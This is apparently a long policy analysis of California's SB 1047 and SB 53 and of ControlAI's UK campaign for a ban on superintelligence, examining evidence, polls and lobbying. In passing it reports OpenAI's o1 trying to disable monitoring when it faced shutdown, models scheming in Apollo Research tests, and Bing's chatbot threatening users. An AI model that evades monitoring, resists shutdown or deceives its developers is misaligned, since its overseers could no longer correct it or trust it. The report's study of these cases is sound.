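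Andreessen Horowitz noticed this omission and argued that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders, so a developer could avoid the duties by leaving California. The firm also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it would burden commerce between states. The easier the law was to escape by moving, the less it would have burdened companies elsewhere, though a lawyer can make both arguments in case one fails. Courts would have had to decide how far the bill reached, and Wiener had no better grounds for confidence on the point than Y Combinator did.

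Andreessen Horowitz cited Tesla's move to Texas, Apple's new campus in North Carolina, and figures showing that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023 as evidence that companies would leave California. Wiener pointed out that California had kept its lead in technology after passing a strict data privacy law, and that San Francisco had recovered despite predictions that Miami and Austin would replace it. None of these examples separates the effect of an AI safety law from the effects of taxes, housing costs or the end of a hiring boom.

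Meta's decision not to offer advanced AI systems in Europe was a better comparison. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) cited it when they warned Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. The decision shows that a company will sometimes keep a product out of a market because of regulation. But a company can withhold a model from California and still keep its jobs there, so the example supports only the warning about unreleased models.

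### Objections that did not depend on a misreading

The opponents' best technical argument concerned modified models. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a model that someone else had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to make a model "covered". The committee's analysts strongly supported the bill, but wrote of this requirement that it was "not clear that this is possible".

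They had good reason for doubt. According to OpenAI, its models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, which the analysts put at roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI's GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many, according to a leaked figure that may be unreliable. The bill kept the original developer responsible for a model that others had fine-tuned, up to a limit, and a stranger could change the model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of that amount of fine-tuning. Supporters could answer that the developer had only to take reasonable care, and that a company unable to make its model safe to modify should hesitate to publish it. But nobody could say with much confidence what reasonable care would involve.

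The second objection was to measuring danger by computing power. A model trained with 10^26 calculations may be harmless, and a smaller one trained on the right biological data may be dangerous. The committee's analysts acknowledged both possibilities and noted that the European Union had set a threshold ten times lower. Wiener argued that the threshold spared models that tests had already shown to lack dangerous abilities. The bill also allowed the state to change the computing threshold from 2027, but only the Legislature could lower the $100 million minimum, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that to train.

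Many critics wanted lawmakers to regulate how people use AI instead. Andrew Ng, who formerly led the Google Brain research team, told Goldman he would welcome a law against pornographic deepfakes made without consent. This approach puts the duty on the person who does the harm. It works well for deepfakes but badly for a model that can help design a weapon, because the damage may be enormous by the time anyone has misused it. Wiener said other bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination, and no single bill could do everything.

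The evidence of catastrophic harm was thin in 2024. Wiener himself wrote that the models then available to the public could not cause critical harm, as far as tests could show. The committee's analysts thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could do so. To show that the danger was serious, they relied mainly on open letters, including the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction, and listed their distinguished signatories. The one real argument they quoted came from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which warned that waiting for harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

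That is a good argument for preparing early, but it does not show that these duties were the right preparation. House Science Committee Democrats saw no clear benefit to the public and preferred to monitor open models for signs of danger. Supporters could reasonably reply that the bill would have produced some of the evidence its critics said was missing. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to publish their safety protocols with only limited redactions.

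Members of Congress also made a claim about the bill that was out of date. The Nation (2024) quotes a letter in which they told Wiener that the bill required companies to follow guidance that did not yet exist, from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An earlier version had told developers to "implement" such guidance, but the June amendments changed this to "consider". The Nation was right that the complaint was untrue of the current bill, though it had a basis in the earlier version.

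### Endorsements passed from hand to hand

Li's article gave California politicians an expert to cite. On 16 August Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represents San Francisco, came out against the bill and cited Li as one of the world's leading thinkers on AI. Five days later OpenAI wrote to Wiener opposing the bill and cited members of California's congressional delegation, of whom Pelosi was the most prominent.

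Li had made specific claims that a reader could test. Some were debatable, like the one about the kill switch, and others were wrong, like her claim that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every possible use of their models. Pelosi mainly passed on Li's reputation, and OpenAI could then cite Pelosi's. A legislator who counted three separate judgements against the bill would have overcounted, because Pelosi's relied on Li's. OpenAI did have its own expertise and separately argued that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate the most powerful models.

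Pelosi also spoke the day after Wiener announced his August amendments, so she was relying on criticism of a version that was about to change. Her statement signaled to many Democrats in Sacramento that they could oppose the bill without breaking with their party, though it is unknown how many took it that way.

Supporters also appealed to well-known names. In his July letter, Wiener called Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio the "godfathers of AI" and stressed that both had endorsed the bill. The committee's analysis used the same title and mentioned their Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. Hinton and Bengio shared that award with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the bill, so an outsider could not choose between them on credentials alone.

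Readers also could not tell from the experts' interests who was right about the bill. Li had recently founded a company, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, and LeCun worked for a company that published open models. Hinton had left Google and had less obvious reason to favour either side, but he could still have been wrong. The experts were most useful when they argued in public. Bengio answered Li in Fortune that same month, so readers could compare their arguments.

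Both camps also tried to dismiss their opponents by questioning their motives. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, responded to a list of supporters linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with existential risk, by writing "EA just doing EA things". Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was tied to one of the bill's sponsors, said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". Neither remark is evidence about whether a developer should have to test its model. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz had also set up a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would let China take the lead and supplied a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Investors in the same circle later spent heavily on elections.

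### Two polls, two descriptions

After the veto, Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, issued a statement titled *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), but opponents had a poll showing the reverse.

In late August the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked Californians about a law requiring companies to test advanced AI for safety. The institute told respondents that developers would be liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. Of those polled, 70% supported the bill and 13% opposed it.

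The California Chamber of Commerce, which was campaigning against the bill, told respondents that it would create a new state agency to decide how companies could develop AI. The Chamber also told them that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for failing to carry out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that some people said companies would leave and take jobs with them. After this description, 28% of respondents supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

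The institute's question was closer to the bill's text. Small start-ups did not train models that cost $100 million, and the bill gave officials no general power to give them orders. But the institute's wording favoured the bill. It mentioned no costs or opposing arguments, and few people will say they oppose safety tests or appropriate precautions. Most respondents probably knew little about the bill beyond what the pollster had just told them. The polls show that Californians liked the idea of testing AI for safety and disliked the idea of bureaucrats fining small firms. That is useful to a campaigner, but it is poor evidence of what Californians would have thought after studying the bill.

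### The governor's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether people used a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, so that a large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions.

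NVCA and the California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint, that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. Newsom did not repeat the claims about jail, start-ups, open models or companies leaving the state. He mentioned innovation, and began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

The veto message's reasoning has weaknesses. If small models are also dangerous, a legislature could widen the law or pass a second one while still regulating the large models. The setting in which people use a model matters greatly when it screens job applicants, but much less when the worry is that it might give someone the design of a weapon. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, annotated the message line by line and remarked that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing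 it and following it. His summary leaves out the audits and penalties, but it is a fair answer to the idea that the bill prescribed strict technical standards.

Newsom also disagreed with opponents who saw no problem to solve or no role for California, and he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted any rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science". These positions are compatible because tests and measured trends can provide evidence before a disaster happens. But he did not say in his veto message how much evidence would be enough, so it was unclear what would persuade him to sign a bill.

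Newsom's veto message does not prove why he vetoed the bill. Governors choose which reasons to publish, and a flaw in a bill's design is a more dignified reason than pressure from donors or a former Speaker. At a conference in San Francisco twelve days earlier, Newsom had said that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, a concern he left out of the message. The opponents' claim about open models had evidently reached him. The public record cannot show whether that claim decided the matter, or whether Pelosi, the companies or his own advisers did. CalChamber (2024) thanked him and said that the bill would have stifled innovation, but its response adds no evidence about his motives.

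The bill passed both houses comfortably at the end of August, so the campaign had not turned the Legislature against it. It failed because the governor vetoed it.

Published corrections had a limited effect. After Wiener's July letter, Andreessen Horowitz accepted his point about what perjury meant and changed its argument, but continued to oppose the bill. The perjury clause was removed six weeks after he had explained that it applied only to people who lied. Brookings published its analysis on 27 September, two days before the veto and a month after the Legislature had finished with the text. Newsom repeated none of the four misrepresentations it described, possibly because he had read a correction or had never believed them.

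On the day he vetoed the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop rules based on evidence. The group included Fei-Fei Li, according to the website California Compute.

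## California's expert working group and SB 53

The panel that Newsom announced alongside his veto became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. He chose three people to lead it: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads the computing college at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published their final report in June 2025. That September Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, a narrower bill by Scott Wiener, who said he had drawn on the report. Because the expert review came between the veto and the signature, it is possible to ask whether it improved the judgement.

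### How the group worked

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) drew on published research, company documents and history, and included no new experiments. Li had opposed SB 1047 less than two months before her appointment. But the draft's 24 outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had argued for that bill, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has co-written that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful. Reviewers did not necessarily agree with the result, but an obviously one-sided draft would have been hard to get past people with such different views.

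The group put its draft online in March 2025 with a feedback form and received more than 60 submissions. Universities, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The final report summarises the criticisms without names, so a reader can't tell which company asked for what unless the company published its own comments. The group kept its view on many points, but it added new evidence about the risks, criticised thresholds based on computing power more sharply, and raised the question of protecting whistleblowers who are not employees.

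The group's report considered what a state may reasonably require while the evidence is incomplete. It took no position on any bill and did not settle the 2024 disputes over jail, start-ups and open models. It did not correct the false claims about SB 1047, and it described the bill's threshold as one of cost alone, leaving out computing power.

### What counted as evidence

In medicine, "evidence-based" often means based on randomised trials. The group thought the science of AI too immature for that standard and accepted a wider range of evidence, including simulations, adversarial tests (in which researchers try to make a model misbehave), theoretical predictions and historical comparisons. It argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do great harm. That is true, but physicists could make the prediction because they had a well-tested theory of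 fission. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained model will do, and the group says methods of testing models are not yet rigorous.

The group's argument relies heavily on three historical cases. The early internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and its security flaws proved hard to remove later. In 1988 a graduate student's program, meant only to count the machines online, compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day and disabled or slowed many of them. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but publicly emphasised doubt. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. The group took its motto, "trust but verify", from the last two cases. It means that governments should use what companies know, but have outsiders check it.

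These comparisons are narratives as well as evidence. They show that companies can hide what they know, which is a good reason to require disclosure. They give weaker support for expecting AI to be dangerous, because in each case the warnings turned out to be right. A fair test of early regulation would also need cases in which the alarm was false or the rules did more harm than good. Some commenters complained that the group described successful policies and left out failures. Others complained that AI companies publish far more about safety than tobacco companies ever did. The group replied to the second complaint by saying it did not assume AI companies had the same motives as tobacco companies.

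It also cited the Stern Review, a British government study that put the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions at 1% of world output a year and the cost of inaction at 5% or more. Stern could compare the two because economists had models of both. No one has produced a similar comparison for AI that experts broadly accept.

### What it concluded about catastrophic risk

The group followed an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report in dividing the risks by the state of the evidence. Harm was already well established for scams, nonconsensual sexual images, bias and breaches of privacy. Evidence was growing but inconclusive for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

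The group wrote that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown even between its March draft and its June report. Much of this evidence came from AI companies. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI had reported that its o1 model, when given signs that it was being monitored and would be shut down, tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of trials. The group called such behaviour benign at present but a possible sign of worse to come. Company reports are useful as evidence because a company has an obvious reason not to publish bad news about its product. But they are hard to check, and a company may also gain from appearing to have a powerful model.

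The report gives no probability of catastrophe. It says that if the people with the most extreme fears are right, which the group did not claim to know, inaction would be extremely harmful. That argument alone would justify almost any precaution, since it leaves out how likely the danger is and how burdensome the precaution would be. It works better for the less burdensome measures the group actually proposed. A company that already has a safety plan can publish it with little effort, and a small chance of preventing a disaster may be reason enough. A ban on a model would need a stronger case. The group accordingly told legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine.

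The working group's firmest numbers were about how little AI developers disclose. In a 2024 index, 14 developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use. Those scores support disclosure rules however likely catastrophe is.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the group had published anything. On 9 July, three weeks after the group's final report, he turned the bill into a disclosure measure for the largest companies, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Legislature narrowed the bill in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, sets out the amended bill and quotes the report beside many of the bill's provisions.

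| | SB 1047, final text | Working group's report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | developers of models above 10^26 calculations and $100 million | no single threshold; computing power at most as a first filter | developers above 10^26 calculations; the fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in view | mass casualties, or $500 million of damage in some cases | marginal risk, with no figure | death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
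| Safety plan | write, follow and publish one, with redactions | publish safety and security practices | write, follow and publish one, with redactions |
| Dangerous models | no release at unreasonable risk; ability to shut down | no recommendation | no equivalent |
| Outside checks | yearly audit from 2026 | independent assessment, with legal protection for researchers | disclose how far outsiders took part |
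| Incidents | report within 72 hours | mandatory reports by developers, voluntary ones by users | report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
| Whistleblowers | protection for employees | consider covering contractors | protection for employees who work on the gravest safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for later violations | no figure | $1 million per violation |

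The report accounts for the shift from controlling models to disclosing information about them, the public's right to report incidents, and a new duty on large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The group had stressed that a model can cause problems inside a company before the company releases it. SB 53 also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the bill's definitions every year, much as the group had advised, although only the Legislature can change them.

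SB 53 kept SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, although the report had not argued for it. The bill dropped the release ban and the shutdown rule, although the report had not argued against either. Dropping them removed some of the hardest objections to SB 1047. SB 53 requires a developer to state what precautions it takes and to follow them, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to guarantee that it could shut down its model and to take reasonable care against harm that others might cause with it. SB 53 also exempts false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, which makes another dispute about honest mistakes unlikely.

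SB 53 does not require audits, although the group's report had called independent assessment essential and had concluded from the history of tobacco that disclosure alone is not enough. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030. According to the committee's analysis, the Legislature removed this requirement, dropped whistleblower protection for contractors, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million "to address opposition concerns". A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

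The revenue threshold is also a poor match for the report's advice. The group warned against sorting AI developers by ordinary measures of company size, because a small firm can build an influential and risky model, and gave DeepSeek in China as an example. It accepted that such a threshold makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups. SB 53 has that aim, but it also places lighter duties on a small firm with a dangerous model.

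### Better judgement or a weaker bill?

The September cuts suggest that the bill passed because it required less. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill at the time of the hearing, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the Legislature amended it further. The committee warned that some groups' positions might not reflect the latest changes.

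Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, with support from labour unions, civil society, AI safety groups and one frontier developer, Anthropic. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic said in its endorsement that it would prefer federal rules but that the technology would advance before Washington acted. It praised the working group's approach and the bill's reliance on disclosure rather than detailed technical requirements.

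Weakening the bill had little visible effect on the votes in the Legislature. The Senate passed the final SB 53 by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30–9 for SB 1047 a year earlier. In the Assembly, support rose from 48 votes to 59, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 53* (2025), though an election had changed some of the members. Both bills had comfortable majorities, so the question is why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047.

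Newsom's published objections to SB 1047 don't explain well why he signed SB 53. The newer bill keeps two features he had criticised, the focus on the largest models and the disregard for how people use them. Its revenue threshold also limits the full duties to even fewer developers. It does meet his complaint about stringent standards, since it sets hardly any. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". He therefore did not sign it simply because he was convinced that it matched the danger.

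The report had urged California to offer a blueprint for "well-balanced policies beyond its borders". In his signing statement, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes, Newsom called the law a blueprint and praised "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". The borrowed wording shows that Newsom or his staff had read the report, but a politician can borrow an expert's words to defend a decision he has made for other reasons. The names on the report were also useful to supporters of SB 53, who cited it. Nancy Pelosi had cited Li, one of the report's co-leads, against SB 1047 in 2024.

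The order of events suggests that the expert review settled what kind of law California would have, while bargaining settled how strong it would be. The Senate passed SB 53 37–0 in May without the disclosure duties, and Wiener added them after the report. He could have left the bill as it was if a weak one had been all that anyone wanted. But the audits were dropped in September, and they would probably have stayed if the experts' advice had decided everything. It is unknown whether Newsom would have signed the July version.

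### The argument over waiting for evidence

Researchers were meanwhile arguing about what "evidence-based" policy should mean. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, wrote with sixteen co-authors that "highly committal" AI policy should rest on a high standard of evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that such a standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence.

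They argue in part that the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never publicly explained what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. And a record of safe operation is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A government that acts only on existing evidence will tend to overlook whatever companies hide or researchers can't easily study.

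The rest of Casper and colleagues' critique concerns motive. They point out that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors, including Li, had ties to for-profit companies. They also print three calls for more evidence, one each on tobacco, climate change and AI, and invite readers to guess which is which. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the guessing game is a weaker argument because sincere requests for evidence sound just like stalling.

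In July 2025, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues gave more weight to producing evidence in their *Science* paper *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. They argued that policy should both draw on science and speed up the collection of evidence, and that where experts disagree about a risk, legislators should look for ways to find out more. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments can help scientists work towards consensus, including agreement on what remains uncertain. All three leaders of the California group and both of its lead writers co-wrote the paper, so it should not count as separate confirmation of the group's report.

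By then the two camps agreed about disclosure. Casper and colleagues hold that a lack of evidence is a reason to require companies to document and report what they do, and the working group recommended much the same. The camps still differ over more burdensome measures, such as blocking a release, where the evidence dilemma is most acute. SB 53 avoids the problem by leaving such measures out. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, published by the free-market Reason Foundation, presents this as the law's main virtue.

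### What the disclosures have produced

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It only partly addresses selective disclosure, because companies still design the tests and write the reports. A large developer must follow its own safety plan, but the law sets no standard for the plan, so a company can reduce its obligations by promising less. ARI objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies as a whistleblower. Employees who don't qualify still have California's general protection for reporting legal violations, but releasing a risky model may not break any law.

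The definition of a reportable incident limits the evidence further. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts without any injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The group had recommended starting with a narrow definition so that trivial reports would not bury important ones, but California's version leaves out many near misses, which can give warning before anyone is hurt. An intrusion like the July attack on Hugging Face might not have to be reported if it injured nobody. The group also cautioned that many people fail to file reports even when the law requires them, as with bad reactions to vaccines.

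As of November 2026, the public can see little beyond the safety plans and model reports that developers post themselves. The model reports may be the "system cards" that several companies published before the law. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The office's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, so there is no official public count of incidents yet, and outsiders cannot tell whether the reporting system captures them.

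*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, calls the law a critical first step. It says that once-hypothetical risks, such as models breaking into outside databases, are now documented, and that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The writers are not detached judges of the law, because the lead writer, Scott Singer, also co-wrote the working group's report, and Cuéllar was among the contributors. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53. His move is relevant to his 2026 assessment of the law, but it is not evidence that the prospect of a job influenced him in 2025.

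New York and Illinois have followed California in passing similar frontier AI laws. California returned to verification in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI audits and create a state register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Setting standards for auditors does not require developers to hire one, a duty that was removed from SB 53, but it makes such a duty easier to impose later. On 18 November, six weeks before the first incident summary was due, the state recommended further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

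## The campaign on superintelligence in the UK Parliament

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, the British Parliament had no comparable bill before it. That autumn ControlAI, a UK non-profit, began asking British parliamentarians one by one to take a public position on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. The group believes that superintelligence could cause human extinction and wants governments to prohibit it. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, and in September a Labour MP introduced a ban that ControlAI had drafted. Meanwhile, parliamentary committees questioned companies, regulators and critics about AI and reached conclusions that only partly overlap with the campaign's.

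### Cold outreach and briefings

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, so it wrote to members who had never heard of it and kept writing to those who didn't answer. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, delivered 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She met parliamentarians at 126 and only staff at the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

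In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimated that 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots now and then. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones".

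García Martínez asked the people she briefed to support a short statement. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI is a global priority. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

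Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but the number of supporters passed 100 around December 2025 and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. Of those, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

### One in three, then one in two

In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported the campaign when she asked them to. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti put the rate at about one in two. The most precise figure, 48.5%, comes from lgonza's Effective Altruism Forum assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. It counts only politicians who did not already support the campaign when ControlAI met them, and it excludes anyone who signed by email.

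Those exclusions are sensible, but the denominator still includes only people who agreed to a meeting about AI risk, so a peer who ignored five emails does not count as a refusal. The 48.5% therefore does not imply that half of Parliament would sign if ControlAI met everyone. By lgonza's count, the signatories make up 8.9% of all UK parliamentarians.

Briefings also do not seem to account for all the signatures. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by May 2026. At a rate of 48.5%, these would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so would have come about in other ways, unless several parliamentarians attended the same meetings. Some of those 47 signatories may have held these views for years.

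The rise from a third to a half may not mean that the briefings became more persuasive. Someone who heard a briefing in April 2025 and signed in October would have counted as a refusal in the first figure and a success in the second. AI was also in the news more by 2026. Neither rate has a comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the same people would have signed if ControlAI had only sent them the text. Zelizer's randomised briefings in an American statehouse did have a comparison group, and they gained about one cosponsor for every 20 legislators. Cosponsoring a bill is a different commitment from signing a statement, but the lower figure is a reason not to credit the briefings with every signature that followed.

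### Names first, arguments second

García Martínez openly says that she starts with famous people because they have an authority that campaigners lack. If she simply said that AI could cause extinction, the parliamentarian would ask how, and she thinks a campaigner's answer would not be convincing. She hands over the list of people who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As they take in the names, some parliamentarians remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates."

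At this stage the parliamentarian is relying on cues. Some are good, since Hinton and Bengio helped invent the technology, but Gates's name is mostly just familiar. The Nobel Prizes that Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind won in 2024 add less than they appear to, because they were for scientific achievements, not forecasts.

The statement's opening sentence accurately reports what those people said, but it omits how far AI researchers disagree about the risk. A parliamentarian with no other source could easily mistake the signatories' view for that of the whole field.

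After the names, García Martínez explains that engineers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line, and that nobody fully understands what training produces. She uses a video of less than two minutes about experiments in which AI models schemed against their instructions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran the experiments. She also points out that companies must show that bridges, medicines and aircraft are safe before the public uses them, and asks why AI should be different.

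This last argument depends on AI being comparable to those industries, as she acknowledges. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for a system more capable than its makers. That may be a good reason not to build such a system. It also means that a duty to prove safety could amount to a ban, which a parliamentarian who supports that duty for bridges may not have noticed.

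A 45-minute meeting leaves more room for thought than a petition does. García Martínez says parliamentarians valued the chance to ask "silly questions", and she tells other campaigners to admit uncertainty and never to change their message to suit a party. But the person answering the questions is always an advocate. When someone suggests that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment, García Martínez can reply that Hinton left Google to speak out and that some employees gave up valuable shares to do so, and nobody is there to argue that Hinton is sincere but mistaken.

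### Colleagues and constituents

García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win because they could not point to anyone else who had signed. Numbers then grew steadily, one briefing at a time. After 40 or 50 had signed, she says, signatures became easier to get because supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted taking part.

This is plausible, since Zelizer found that briefing one legislator also moved the legislator who shared the office. But the totals do not show support accelerating for long. If the campaign started in December 2024, as lgonza says, ControlAI gained its first 100 supporters at about eight a month and the next 25 at about five. At the end of July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the number as more than 125. The campaign may have already won over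 the parliamentarians who were easiest to persuade, or its staff may have turned to drafting legislation. García Martínez also attributes the growing interest to the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development, which would have had some effect without any briefings.

Supporters who followed earlier supporters do not confirm the danger independently, any more than Pelosi confirmed Li's criticisms of SB 1047 by citing her.

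Constituents' emails probably mattered less. Miotti reports more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers through ControlAI's online tools, in the US and UK combined. According to lgonza, British subscribers sent just over 10,000, and these emails alone produced perhaps five to ten signatures. MPs can learn from such emails that voters are worried, which is relevant in a democracy, but the emails add no evidence about AI.

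### What a signature shows about understanding

García Martínez calls a public stance "a tangible, verifiable signal" that parliamentarians understand the issue and care about it. Anyone can check that a parliamentarian signed, but the signature doesn't show that they understand the issue. She also advises campaigners to offer simple lines that parliamentarians can repeat to constituents, such as "AI is grown, not built". A person can repeat and believe that line without knowing how a well-informed sceptic would reply.

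Signing still shows more than praising a briefing does. Politicians are polite to visitors, as García Martínez notes, so their praise means little, but putting their names next to "extinction" carries some risk of ridicule, especially for the first few who sign. Some supporters also had relevant experience. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, among them.

The statement reports that eminent people consider extinction from AI a risk worth reducing, so a parliamentarian could sign it while thinking the chance remote. People sometimes describe it as committing supporters to more than this. lgonza, for example, writes that it recognises AI extinction risk. Its supporters call for binding regulation, and it does not mention a ban.

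Supporters also want different things. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who has led the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that the UK was "being left behind when it comes to AI development" and that success would include serious investment in British AI. She also wants the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. These aims are compatible, since the statement favours specialised AI, but someone who signs mainly because they worry about dependence on American companies is making a different judgement from someone who expects extinction.

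### A comparison with eight other campaigns

The assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found it to be one of the fastest and most efficient. By its estimate, ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each full-time employee working on Parliament. Zero Hour, a small group campaigning for a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45 a year.

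The total for the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, includes only MPs, while ControlAI's also includes peers and members of three other legislatures. Only about 46 of ControlAI's 125 supporters were MPs, and only MPs can vote in the Commons. Counting only MPs in lgonza's figures changes the ranking.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
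|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 | 10–20 |

By this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. But the comparison puts ControlAI at a disadvantage in other ways. Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour started, and Boris Johnson joined the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch. ControlAI began with an unfamiliar subject and no insiders. The Big Ask asked MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little. Two of the eight campaigns are barely comparable, since one recruited local councillors and the other collected pledges from voters.

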